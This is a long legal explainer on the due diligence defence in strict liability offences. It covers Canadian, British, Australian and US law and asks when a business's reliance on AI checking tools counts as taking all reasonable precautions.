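# When relying on an AI tool counts as taking all reasonable precautions

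## Strict liability offences and the due diligence defence

In criminal law, the due diligence defence lets a person or business escape conviction for certain regulatory offences by proving that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid committing them. It appears mostly in food, product safety, environmental and workplace safety law, where the prosecution often does not have to show that anyone meant to do wrong. The defence developed around checks carried out by people, such as a cashier asking a customer's age or an inspector looking at a pipe. Businesses can now hand some of those checks to an AI tool, meaning software that uses machine learning to make or support them. Whether a court will accept reliance on such a tool depends first on what the defence requires of any defendant.

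### Offences with and without a guilty mind

In most of criminal law, the prosecution has to prove a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which means that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly, or knew the facts that made the act a crime. Carelessness is not enough, so someone who fails to ask a question that any prudent person would have asked does not have a guilty mind.

Requiring proof of a guilty mind works badly when a dairy sells contaminated milk. The customer is just as ill whatever the managers were thinking, and an outsider can rarely prove what that was. British courts began to drop the requirement for petty offences in the mid-nineteenth century, and the practice spread. The leading account of the reasons, and of the problems that followed, is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a pollution case about a city's refuse site. Justice Dickson, writing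 for a unanimous court, recalled an earlier prosecution over undersized lobsters, in which the judges had warned that requiring proof of evil intent would turn the statute into a "legislative sieve".

The simplest alternative is to convict on the act alone, which lawyers call absolute liability. Its supporters argued that people take more care when they know no excuse will work. They also argued that proving fault in every petty case would swamp the courts, and that the fines were small and the stigma slight. Dickson found the arguments on the other side stronger. Nobody had shown that absolute liability produces more care, and a business already taking every reasonable measure has little reason to add another if it won't help in court. Judges hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway, so hearing it earlier would add little work. The penalties were also no longer trivial. Fines for such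 offences had once been $20 or $25, but the city faced up to $5,000 for a first conviction, and the statute also allowed a prison term.

Dickson recognised three categories of offence. For *mens rea* offences, the prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. For strict liability offences, the prosecution must prove only the prohibited act, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving reasonable care. For absolute liability offences, reasonable care is not a defence.

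Canadian courts presume that a regulatory offence is one of strict liability. If the statute uses words such as "knowingly" or "wilfully", the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. A court finds absolute liability only if there is a clear sign that the legislature intended it, based on the wording, the subject matter, the penalty and the regulatory scheme as a whole. vLex's *R. v. Pontes (P.)*, a case summary, records one such sign, a driving ban that followed certain convictions "automatically and without notice".

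The category of an offence can decide a case regardless of how good the equipment was. In *R. v. Hickey*, an Ontario speeding case that Dickson discussed, a driver had trusted his speedometer, which a police officer's test at the scene showed was faulty. One court set the conviction aside because the driver had reasonably believed the reading. In 1976 the Ontario Court of Appeal restored it because speeding was an absolute liability offence, for which a reasonable mistake was no defence. A business charged with an absolute liability offence likewise could not rely on the quality of its AI tool as a defence, though that quality might reduce the sentence.

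Dickson remarked that English courts had kept to the two extremes, full *mens rea* or absolute liability, so a business in England can normally use the due diligence defence only if the statute it is charged under provides one. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence?*, a 2024 law review article by Keen, Manhas and Bouhid, explains that Canadian judges have made the defence available for every strict liability offence and that legislatures have also written it into dozens of statutes.

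### Care, mistake and the burden of proof

The Canadian defence has two branches, and either is enough. Under the reasonable care branch, the accused proves that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the event. Under the mistake of fact branch, the accused proves that it reasonably believed in facts that, if true, would have made its conduct innocent. Keen and colleagues give the example of a company that believes its monitoring has found no harm because a reputable outside laboratory sent it the wrong test results. They add that the mistake branch often fails where the accused knew the facts but missed what followed from them. This limit could matter for AI tools that interpret data a business already holds.

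Both branches use an objective standard. The court compares the accused with a reasonable person in similar circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. Under Dickson's account of the reasonable care branch, an employer whose worker commits the prohibited act must have set up "a proper system" to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. If the employer is a company, the court looks at the care taken by the people who direct it.

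The prosecution must prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt. The accused must then prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, that it took the necessary care. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that usually only the accused knows what it did to avoid the offence, especially when the accused is a large and complex company. Dickson also thought the burden fair because the alternative was absolute liability, under which the accused would have no defence.

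In an ordinary prosecution, a judge left in reasonable doubt by the testimony must acquit. Criminal Law Notebook's *Due Diligence*, a reference page on Canadian law, cites rulings that the accused does not get the benefit of the doubt on the issue of diligence. A manager whose account might be true can therefore lose if nothing supports it. An accused that offers no evidence of its precautions does not establish the defence. The city in *Sault Ste. Marie* had offered none because the lower courts had focused on other questions, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial to let the city present evidence.

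In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a travel agency charged with misleading advertising challenged the reversed burden of proof under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Supreme Court found that the burden breached the presumption of innocence but held, by five votes to four, that the breach was justified. Justice Rick Libman, writing twenty years later in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, said the Court "barely" upheld it. The judges who upheld the burden reasoned that enforcement would become virtually impossible if prosecutors had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt. According to a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, a unanimous court later affirmed the decision three times.

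### Mistakes about the law

Reasonable ignorance of the facts can excuse a defendant, but reasonable ignorance of the law normally cannot. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this rule against an insurer in *La Souveraine, Compagnie d'assurance générale v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013). The insurer had allowed a broker with no Quebec licence to issue certificates to dealerships there. It believed the broker did not need a licence because the certificates depended on a master policy signed in Ontario.

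The insurer had some grounds for its belief. The broker's lawyers had advised that the arrangement was lawful, and every other province accepted it. The insurer had also explained its position in a letter to the Quebec regulator. The regulator did not answer, and more than six months later it issued 56 statements of offence. The court upheld all 56 convictions. In the court's view, due diligence covers the care taken to carry out a legal duty but not the care taken to find out what the duty is. A business that enters a field requiring special knowledge has to acquire it, and that includes learning the rules.

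Canadian law makes one narrow exception, for officially induced error, where an official's advice has led the accused to misunderstand the law. In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the defence exists, but found that the accused who raised it had not established it, and entered convictions. Justice Abella, dissenting alone in *La Souveraine*, would have extended the exception to a business that reasonably relied on a regulator's silence.

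The distinction between mistakes of fact and mistakes of law matters a good deal for AI tools. If a tool misreads a temperature log and a food business believes its freezers stayed cold, the business has made a mistake of fact. If a manager asks a language model whether a discharge needs a permit and acts on a wrong answer, the mistake is one of law. Under the reasoning in *La Souveraine*, it would not matter how carefully the business had chosen the model. The exception for advice from an official would not apply either, because a software supplier is not an official.

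### *Croydon v Pinch a Pound*

A High Court case about a corner shop, *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), illustrates how the English defence works in practice. Selling a knife or blade to anyone under 18 is an offence under section 141A of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The seller has a defence if it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence.

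On a Saturday in November 2008, trading standards officers (local officials who enforce consumer law) sent two 15-year-old boys into the shop, which had traded for about 35 years with a clean record. The boys took a utility knife with a retractable blade from an open display and bought it without challenge. The cashier later said the staff had known the boys were under age, but she had assumed they were with an adult.

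The company relied on its signs, its staff training and its refusals book.

Neither the officer nor the boys had seen any sign. Nine months later the company's solicitor photographed several, handwritten on paper and taped to the counter. The one facing customers said the shop did not sell under-18s "any items considered offensive", but did not mention knives. The lower court accepted that signs had probably been up on the day, but thought they were homemade and needed correcting.

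The two brothers who ran the shop trained each worker orally, gave them nothing in writing and kept no record of the training. One brother, the company's director, had learned which goods the law restricted from newspapers and from looking at other shops. He did not know that trading standards had a website for shopkeepers. He considered a utility knife a tool, not a knife, and one of his assistants thought the same. She also believed that the age limit for lighter gas was 16, when it was 18, and said the other brother had told her this.

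The refusals book was meant to record each sale that staff turned down, with a description of the customer, though no law required one. The same assistant estimated that she refused about one sale a day, but she had made only one entry, which left roughly 20 refusals unrecorded. No entry described a customer. The director said he looked at the book every evening, had noticed the faults and had asked staff to add descriptions.

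Magistrates convicted and fined the company. On appeal, the Crown Court criticised all three precautions but acquitted the company, saying that the company had "just persuaded" it. The prosecution took the case to the High Court.

The High Court criticised the lower court for apparently asking whether the company was negligent and its state of mind reprehensible. That wording comes from Lord Diplock's speech in *Tesco v Nattrass*, a 1971 House of Lords ruling on a supermarket's liability. Mr Justice Roderick Evans thought it risked reintroducing a guilty mind requirement into an offence that has none. He said the statutory words are ordinary English and courts should rarely need to replace them. Lord Justice Pill added that, in this setting, failing to take all reasonable precautions is itself reprehensible.

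The other error was the acquittal. The High Court asked whether any reasonable court could have acquitted on those findings, decided that none could, and sent the case back with a direction to convict. Because the findings on every precaution were so critical, the judgment does not set the minimum a small shop must do. It does establish that a long clean record and some effort on each precaution are not enough when the effort is this poor.

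A business must prove both reasonable precautions and due diligence, and this is the holding that matters most for other kinds of check. Reasonable precautions are the preventive measures the business sets up. Due diligence is the care it takes to see that staff follow those measures, that someone maintains them, and that they remain adequate for the risk and the business. The two can overlap, since choosing precautions also requires diligence, but the High Court warned that a court looking only at diligence may overlook the precautions.

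The refusals book was a sensible precaution that failed for lack of diligence. The director saw that staff were filling it in badly and asked them to improve, but they did not. The training had a deeper fault, because it taught the wrong age for lighter gas. The brothers did not know the right age, so even supervising the training every day would not have corrected it. Their belief that a utility knife was only a tool did not help them either. Lord Justice Pill observed that what counts is the statute's classification, not the seller's. A shop that set up age-check software to flag only the goods its owner regarded as knives would make the same mistake.

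### Why "all reasonable" does not mean "all possible"

A court considers the defence only after something has gone wrong, so the defence could never succeed if the failure itself proved a lack of care. The High Court said plainly that an unlawful sale does not rule it out. In 2008 the shop had no policy of asking for proof of age from anyone who looked under 21. It adopted one after officers distributed leaflets in December 2009, but this change did not by itself show that the earlier arrangements were unreasonable. The same reasoning would protect a business that replaced or retrained its AI tool after an error.

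What is reasonable depends on the danger and the business. In *Pinch a Pound* the court weighed public concern about knife crime against the size and nature of a corner shop. Canadian courts use longer lists of factors. Keen and colleagues describe one from a Yukon case that covers the gravity and likelihood of the potential harm, the alternatives available, the skill expected of the accused and the matters beyond its control. Prosecutors have an obvious way to attack any automated check under the alternatives factor, since they can usually name another product or an extra human inspection. But the accused need not have taken every step that someone can think of afterwards. In a 1997 passage quoted by the Criminal Law Notebook, a British Columbia judge distinguished "all reasonable steps" from "all conceivable steps". Following industry practice helps the accused but is not conclusive, and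 an inadequate practice offers no protection. A business therefore could not rest its defence on its competitors having bought the same software.

Whether Canadian courts keep to this in practice is disputed. Keen and colleagues argue that judges increasingly reason from hindsight and are moving towards a standard of perfection. They cite a 2023 decision that convicted a mine's president partly because the mine had no "fool proof system" for monitoring its discharges. Such a requirement would worry anyone relying on a tool with a known error rate. But the case is weak evidence that the law has changed, because the president had not run a pure due diligence defence and a higher court reversed the decision in part in 2024. Keen and colleagues are also not neutral, since two are partners in a commercial law firm and the third is a company lawyer at Rio Tinto Alcan, and the company's own conviction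 is among the cases they criticise. Still, the pattern they describe is a practical risk, because a missed step looks obvious after an accident and the accused must show that it was not obvious beforehand.

### The question for AI tools

When a business hands a check to an AI tool, the defence therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether choosing this tool for this check in this workplace was a reasonable precaution, given the harm an error could cause and what the business knew or could have found out about the tool's errors. The second is whether the business monitored the tool in use diligently enough to notice if staff ignored the alerts, an update changed the results, or the tool began to pass items it should have stopped.

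## What the statutes say about relying on someone else's checks

Statutes word the due diligence defence differently, and the differences matter most to a business that left a check to somebody else. Some statutes have only the general formula the High Court applied in *Pinch a Pound*. Others add a third-party limb, which lets the accused point to another person's act, default or information. A few set conditions that a check must meet before anyone can rely on it. None of the provisions below mentions AI, so the question is how words written for suppliers, employees and laboratories apply to software.

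### Section 21 of the Food Safety Act

Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, begins with a general defence that any food business can use, including a manufacturer. The accused must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid an offence by itself or "by a person under his control".

The section then provides two easier routes for businesses further down the supply chain. A business that meets the requirements of either route counts as having established the general defence. The routes are open only to a business that neither prepared the food nor imported it into Great Britain, and only for certain offences. These originally included selling food that failed the safety requirements (section 8), selling food that was not what the customer asked for (section 14) and describing food falsely (section 15).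 The Food Standards Agency's official guide, *The Food Safety Act 1990* (2009), explains that section 8 has since been removed. Other regulations now contain the offence of selling unsafe food, and the law firm CMS describes a similar route under the Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013.

One route, in subsection (3), requires the business to prove that the offence was due to the act or default of another person outside its control, or to information that such a person supplied. The business must also prove either that it carried out all reasonable checks of the food or that it was reasonable to rely on the supplier's checks. Finally, it must not have known of the offence or had any reason to suspect it.

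The words about relying on someone else's checks cover only checks by "the person who supplied the food". Suppose a shop buys sandwiches from a factory that uses cameras and an image classifier to look for foreign objects. The shop can rely on the factory's check if that is reasonable, and the factory's use of a classifier is one of the facts that affect whether it is. If the shop instead buys scanning software and uses it on deliveries, the scan is one of the shop's own checks, because the software company did not supply the food. The shop must then show that it carried out all reasonable checks.

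The other route, in subsection (4), is for a shop selling someone else's brand. The shop must again prove that another person's act, default or information caused the offence, and also that it did not sell the food under its own name or mark and could not reasonably have been expected to know of the offence. It need not have checked the food. A supermarket selling own-label soup cannot use this route, so it has to show reasonable checks under subsection (3) or rely on the general defence.

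Buying an AI tool could leave a seller of branded food worse off under subsection (4), because the tool may give warnings the seller would not otherwise have had. If the tool flags a possible undeclared allergen and nobody reads the alert, the seller will struggle to prove that it could not have been expected to know about the allergen.

A business that wants to blame another person must also notify the prosecutor in writing, giving whatever information it has at the time that identifies or helps to identify that person. It must serve the notice at least seven clear days before the hearing and, if it has already appeared in court over the offence, within a month of that first appearance. A business that misses the deadline needs the court's permission to use this part of the defence.

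Importers can use neither of the easier routes. In its guide, the Food Standards Agency warns them that they cannot rely solely on a warranty from someone outside the jurisdiction of the British courts. The guide is not binding, but the warning is consistent with the structure of section 21, which treats the importer as the business best placed to check food arriving from abroad.

### Product safety and the duty to verify

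*The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* use slightly different words for the general defence, "all reasonable steps" instead of "all reasonable precautions". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that the defence is still available. The larger difference is an express test for relying on information. Under regulation 29, an accused that relied on what somebody else told it must show that the reliance was reasonable in all the circumstances. The court looks in particular at two matters:

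- the steps the accused took to verify the information, and the steps it might reasonably have taken
- whether the accused had any reason to disbelieve it.

Under section 39 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a court can count the failure to take a reasonable verification step against the accused, even if the accused never thought of it. The High Court quoted this test in *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside* (2007), a case about a toy agent's reliance on his supplier's guarantee. Product regulations from 2018 repeat the test in a part headed *Market Surveillance and Enforcement*. They use the term "third party allegation" for a claim that another person's act, default or information caused the offence.

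Section 34 of the *Weights and Measures Act 1985* has the general defence and, as originally enacted, a similar requirement to give notice before blaming another person, but no verification test. A shop charged with selling short-weight packets could still lose if it never weighed one, because a court can treat that as a lack of due diligence. In a product safety case, by contrast, the accused has to prove separately that its reliance was reasonable, however good the rest of its system was.

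Better Regulation's *Regulation 17 Due diligence defence* sets out the defence under the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008, now partly revoked. The accused had to prove both that it took proper care and that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident, information from another person, another person's act or default, or "another cause beyond his control". This list suits software failure better than the food and product safety provisions do. If a pricing tool published a false discount, a trader that could prove it took proper care could have called the discount a mistake or an accident, without having to identify someone else at fault or serve a notice.

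### Workplace safety and corporate mistakes

British workplace safety law uses the standard "so far as is reasonably practicable" for its main duties, rather than "due diligence". The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people to that standard, which means weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. Under section 40, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

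The section contains no third-party limb, so blaming a vendor is not enough to answer the charge. Suppose a warehouse uses a camera system to stop forklift trucks when someone walks nearby, and the system fails to detect a worker. The employer has to explain why it did not do more, such as putting up a barrier. A good detection rate helps only if it shows that the barrier would have added too little safety to justify its cost. The same wording could also hurt an employer that had no such system, because as detection tools become cheaper and better, it gets harder to prove that installing one was not reasonably practicable.

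Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act (OHSA) is closer to the usual formula. Section 66(3), quoted in Szadurski's *Defences to OHSA charges*, gives a defence to an accused who proves "that every precaution reasonable in the circumstances was taken". The subsection lists only some of the Act's duties, but Szadurski explains that the courts allow the defence for every strict liability breach of the Act and its regulations. Section 66(3) also has no third-party limb. Its wording does not specify who must take the precaution, so an employer could argue that a vendor's testing of a tool was one of the precautions. The employer would still need to show that every other reasonable precaution was taken. Szadurski adds that the mistake of fact branch rarely succeeds in these cases because it requires such particular facts.

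Section 12.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code creates a difficulty for fully automated checks. A company charged with a strict liability offence can rely on a mistake of fact only if the employee, agent or officer who carried out the conduct held a mistaken but reasonable belief in facts that would have made it innocent. The company must also prove that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. Inadequate supervision, or inadequate systems for getting relevant information to the right people, can be evidence that it did not exercise due diligence.

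The Attorney-General's Department's official commentary, *12.5 Mistake of fact (strict liability)*, stresses that someone must actually have held the mistaken belief. Ignorance is not enough, even if it is reasonable. If the conduct of several people made up a pollution offence and one of them made a reasonable mistake, the company still has no defence if the others were merely ignorant.

Suppose a treatment plant's software classifies a contaminated water sample as clean and opens the discharge valve without anyone looking at the result. No employee believed anything about that sample, and software is not an "employee, agent or officer". Section 9.2 of the Code may help the company a little, because it treats a person as having considered the facts if they considered them on an earlier occasion and reasonably believed that the circumstances were substantially the same. An operator who had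 reviewed earlier discharges might meet this test, though less easily if the software had changed since. Having a person read each result therefore strengthens the company's legal position in Australia, even if that person rarely catches an error.

### Conditions for selling knives online

The rules on remote knife sales in England and Wales come closest to a statutory standard for an automated check. Section 141B of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*, in force since April 2022, applies when a seller is charged with selling a knife remotely to someone under 18. To establish the due diligence defence, the seller must prove, "as a minimum", that it met four conditions. Three of them concern delivery. The seller must label the package, take care that it reaches an adult, and not send it to a locker.

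Condition A requires the seller to have operated, at the time of the alleged offence, a system for checking the age of people who bought in the same or a similar way as the buyer. The system must have been "likely to prevent" under-18s from buying such articles by that method.

This condition concerns how the system generally performs, so one sale to a child does not show that the seller failed to meet it. A seller using software that estimates age from a selfie could offer as evidence the software's miss rate, which is the share of under-age buyers it wrongly passes. But a vendor's test on adult volunteers does not measure how many 16-year-olds get through, and a figure from before a major update does not show how the system performed on the day of the sale.

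It is unclear how low the miss rate must be. A barrister's article from the London chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) criticised the word "likely" for leaving sellers unsure what system would satisfy it, so a seller could be prosecuted despite believing it had complied. The criticism is fair, but the vagueness also lets sellers adopt better methods without waiting for Parliament to approve them.

Parliament has since decided to replace Condition A. Under section 32 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the seller must either obtain, before the sale, a copy of a physical identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and a photograph of the buyer, or take other steps that ministers prescribe in regulations. In either case, what the seller obtained or did must have been enough to satisfy "a reasonable person" that the buyer was 18 or over.

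The new condition was not yet in force when the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The law firm DWF reported in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions of the Act came into force that June. On 25 November, the Home Office still wrote in *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026) that the Act's measures "will strengthen" online age checks. So for now, sellers should work to the "likely to prevent" test while preparing for the new one.

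Under the change, the court considers the individual sale rather than the system. The new wording does not stop a seller from using software to compare the two pictures. But if the software accepts a photograph that plainly shows a different, much younger person, an excellent record on other sales will not satisfy the condition. The seller would not fail the condition because of a forgery good enough to convince a careful person, even though better software might have caught it.

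Estimating age from a selfie alone would no longer be enough, unless regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament prescribed it. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) records that an amendment to the Bill added the requirement for a physical document and the power to prescribe alternatives. The Act requires only "a photograph of the buyer", but the Home Office's impact assessment, *HOIA 1002 Delivery of Bladed Articles and Bulk Sales*, describes a "current" photograph that lets the seller match the buyer to the document, so a prudent seller would ask for a new one.

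Meeting the conditions will also protect a knife seller less than a crossbow seller. For knives, the conditions remain a minimum, and the seller must still prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. For remote crossbow sales, the same Act makes meeting a nearly identical set of conditions a complete defence. The crossbow seller also need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt.

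### Due care, guaranties and *Park* in the United States

In the United States, companies that make or import many consumer products must certify that the products meet safety rules. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) lets them base a certificate on someone else's test of a component or the whole product. The preamble to CPSC's *Conditions and Requirements for Relying on Component Part Testing or Certification* (2011) explains that relying on another party's test is voluntary. A company that chooses to do so must follow the rule's conditions.

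The main condition in 16 CFR 1109, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 16*, is "due care". The rule defines this as the care that a prudent and competent person in the same line of business would take in similar circumstances, and adds that it "does not permit willful ignorance". Before relying on a certificate or test report, the company must reasonably review it and address any concern about its validity. It must also obtain the supporting documents, which identify the batch, test method, dates, results and tester, and keep them for five years. If it relies on a certificate without due care, the CPSC treats it as having no valid certificate of its own. Due care here is a condition for using another party's paperwork, rather than a defence to a criminal charge.

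Under CPSC's guidance page, *Component Part Testing*, a company must take at least one "affirmative step" to make sure that the report or certificate is valid. Depending on the risk and the supplier, that could mean asking how the samples were chosen, spot checking some results or visiting the factory. A company may be able to do less checking on a long-standing supplier that depends on its business than on a new one. An importer that must make sure a foreign factory keeps testing its products may need evidence that the factory carried out its testing plan, as well as the plan itself.

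An importer could use a language model to read hundreds of test reports and pick out missing batch numbers or impossible dates. That looks like an affirmative step, and probably a more thorough one than a tired employee would manage. But the duty to address concerns means someone has to follow up on what the model finds. Children's products must also be tested by a laboratory the CPSC has accepted, so software that predicted a paint's lead content from its recipe would not meet that requirement, however accurate it was.

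Under section 303(c)(2) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that ships adulterated or misbranded food across state lines can avoid the ordinary criminal penalties if it holds a guaranty, a signed statement from its supplier in the United States that the food is not adulterated or misbranded. The company must have received the food in good faith, but the clause doesn't list verification steps as British product safety law does. Giving a false guaranty is itself an offence, so the criminal risk moves to the supplier who signed it.

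A software vendor cannot provide this protection, because the guaranty must come from the person who supplied the food and must be about the food. A vendor's promise that its tool detects 99.9% of contaminated packets meets neither requirement.

Without a guaranty, the Act leaves little room for an executive to argue that they took care. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was charged over rodent contamination in a Baltimore warehouse. He testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and had asked about the problem after the government wrote to him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. An executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation is liable for failing to do so, even if the government does not prove that they took part in it or knew of it. If the executive produces evidence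 that they were "powerless" to prevent it, the government must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

The defence of powerlessness is far narrower than a defence of reasonable care. The president of a company that uses AI to monitor its warehouses for pests will seldom be powerless, because he can order more traps or a second inspection. Earlier warnings make his position worse. Acme had already had similar trouble at a Philadelphia warehouse, and the Court thought this had put Park on notice that he could not simply rely on his system of delegation. If a monitoring tool had repeatedly missed infestations, that could likewise put the president on notice that he could not simply rely on the tool. A guaranty from Acme's suppliers would not have helped either, because the charges concerned contamination while the food was in Acme's own warehouse.

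### Whether AI fits the third-party limb

The British third-party limb depends on the words "another person". Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" includes companies. It does not include software, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, takes the view that AI has no legal personality. A business therefore cannot serve a notice blaming the tool. It has to name the vendor, or someone else who acted or supplied information.

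Blaming the vendor's "act or default" works best when the vendor did something identifiable, such as releasing an update that switched off the check for one allergen or ignoring a fault that other customers had reported. It is harder to blame the vendor for an ordinary miss. If the vendor disclosed that its classifier misses one faulty packet in 200, it is difficult to find any default in a single miss.

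Courts have a further reason to be cautious. In both food and product safety law, a person whose act or default caused someone else's offence can be guilty of that offence too. If every wrong output were the vendor's act, a software company could face prosecution over food it never handled each time its model made a mistake. The company might have a due diligence defence of its own, but a court could reasonably hesitate to read "act or default" so widely.

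That leaves "information supplied by another person". Whether AI output qualifies probably depends on how the business obtains it. A laboratory that uses AI to read its culture plates and then sends a signed report has supplied information, just as it would if a technician had read them. The answer is less certain for a vendor that runs its own model on a factory's photographs and returns "pass" or "fail". The vendor can be seen as selling an inspection service, which favours the factory, but it has never handled the goods and may know nothing about them except what the factory uploaded.

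A business's claim to have relied on someone else is weaker still when it runs the software on its own computers. A restaurant learns how cold its fridge is by using a thermometer, not from the thermometer's maker, and a court could easily take the same view of an installed classifier. The business could respond that the vendor contributes more than a thermometer's maker does, because the vendor's training determines what the classifier counts as mould. The wording of these statutes does not settle the point.

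The vendor's own statements about the tool fit much better, because a miss rate of 0.5% given for a particular product in a brochure or test report is plainly information from another person. A business that relied on that figure could argue that the offence happened because the figure was wrong. In a product safety case, it would then have to show what it did to verify the figure. An obvious step is a challenge test, in which staff put known faulty items through the check to see whether it catches them. The court would also consider whether the business had any reason to disbelieve the figure, such as a contract term warning customers to review every output.

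This becomes harder if the business configured the tool itself. Many tools let the customer choose how suspicious an item must look to be rejected. A factory that raises that threshold to waste fewer good packets has itself chosen to let more bad ones through. The same goes for a shop that writes the instructions for a language model and leaves out a category of restricted goods. In both cases, the offence is due at least partly to the customer's choice, even if the vendor supplied the software. A vendor that recommended the setting, or installed it without explaining its effect, would be easier to blame.

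A business that does not fit the third-party limb can still use the defence. Under section 21(1) of the Food Safety Act, section 34(1) of the Weights and Measures Act and regulation 29(1) of the product safety regulations, it can argue that its whole system was careful and that the tool failed anyway. It then does not have to name anyone or serve a notice. In a food case it gives up the easier routes, though a manufacturer never had them. In a product safety case it avoids the express verification test but gains little, because a business that never tested its tool would find it hard to prove all due diligence under any of these provisions.

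## Rulings on relying on machines and software

In the English case *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), a crisp manufacturer defeated a prosecution over underweight bags by arguing that it had a careful system and the machine failed anyway. American courts have been less receptive to drivers who blamed their cruise control and to a car auction house that blamed its software. None of these cases involved AI, so they apply to AI tools only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some tools than for others.

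### Golden Wonder's underweight crisps

Underweight bags of crisps had led to convictions before Golden Wonder's case. According to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, returns from 237 of the 287 local weights and measures authorities showed convictions on 14 occasions in 1969–70, with fines totalling £535.

Under the *Weights and Measures Act 1963*, a business committed an offence if it sold a packet containing less than the label stated, regardless of intent. To establish a defence, the accused had to prove both that the offence was due to a mistake, an accident or "some other cause beyond his control", and that they had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

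According to Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases*, Golden Wonder argued that it filled its bags with the best type of machine available, but that no machine could guarantee that every bag would reach its weight. It said that weighing each bag was economically impossible because it produced 20 million a week. (At five seconds a bag, weighing them all would take nearly 700 people working 40 hours each.) Instead, it ran an efficient system of random checks, which ensured that no machine consistently underfilled bags. The court held that these arrangements were enough.

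The company took precautions by using the machines and showed diligence by checking bags at random. The checks were meant to detect a faulty machine. They could not catch every underweight bag, and the company did not claim they could. The court accepted this system, even though the company knew it would let some unlawful bags through, because the company had chosen good equipment and kept monitoring it.

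One provision of the 1963 Act should have made this harder, because a packer could not plead a cause beyond its control if it should have foreseen the cause and could reasonably have allowed for it when filling the packets. Golden Wonder knew its machines would underfill some bags, and it could have aimed a little above the labelled weight. But the exclusion did not apply to mistakes or accidents, and a court might think it unreasonable to add extra crisps to 20 million bags to protect against a few light ones. The council's summary is only a few lines long, so it is better evidence of the result than of the court's reasoning on this point.

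A factory that chooses how strict to make its image classifier could face the same argument. A prosecutor could say that the factory foresaw the misses and should have accepted more wasted food.

The year after the ruling, the MP Janet Fookes asked the government to stop companies from defending short-weight cases by blaming their machines instead of their employees. The minister, Peter Emery, was "not persuaded", according to Hansard. He said that a trader still had to satisfy the court that it had taken all reasonable precautions, and that he had no evidence that the defence was seriously frustrating inspectors. He promised only to keep the matter under review.

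### How the law came to allow for machine error

Parliament later moved in the opposite direction from the one Fookes wanted. In 1979 it passed a bill that judged packaged goods mainly by their average contents. Introducing the bill, the minister Roy Hattersley said that people wrongly believed every packet had to contain at least the labelled amount (Hansard, *Weights and Measures Bill*). The 1963 Act already told courts to consider the average of similar packets and to disregard an "inconsiderable" shortfall in a single one. Nobody could put a figure on "inconsiderable", so inspectors and the Confederation of British Industry had agreed a code. It allowed 2.5% of production to fall below the labelled quantity before anyone prosecuted, which at Golden Wonder's output would have been 500,000 bags a week.

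Hattersley argued mainly that punishing every small error in mechanical packing would cause waste, because packers would overfill their packets or destroy the light ones, and customers would pay for both. Lord Jacques likewise told the Lords that average systems took account of the variation in "modern mechanised filling processes" (Hansard, 1979).

The bill also simplified the defence. Viscount Amory said enforcement authorities worried that a defendant would now have to prove only that it had taken care, which was often easy. The accused still had to prove its care and the prosecution did not have to prove intent, so it was an exaggeration to say, as he had heard, that the change turned the crime into a *mens rea* offence. The general defence in the current Weights and Measures Act requires proof of care alone, so a company in Golden Wonder's position no longer has to show that a machine's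 error was a mistake, an accident or beyond the company's control. This would help a business using AI, because it is hard to say which of those a classifier's wrong answer is.

The average system began on 1 January 1980. A minister's answer in Hansard (1980) explained that inspection would shift from shops towards the premises where businesses filled or imported packages. The rules now in force are *The Weights and Measures (Packaged Goods) Regulations 2006*, which cover most packages from 5 g to 25 kg. Packers must meet three requirements:

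- on average, the packages must contain at least the labelled quantity
- only a small proportion may fall short by more than a set tolerance
- no package may fall short by more than twice that tolerance.

For a 25 g bag of crisps, the tolerance is 9%, rounded up to 2.3 g. A bag holding 24 g is lawful if the average is right. A bag holding less than 22.7 g counts as defective, and even one bag holding less than 20.4 g breaks the rules. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Packaged goods* gives 2.5% as the general limit on defective bags. The old code used the same percentage but counted every bag below the labelled weight, while the current rule counts only bags that are short by more than the tolerance. If a machine's fills average exactly 25 g and vary evenly around it, half the bags will weigh slightly less than the label states, and the packer will have done nothing wrong.

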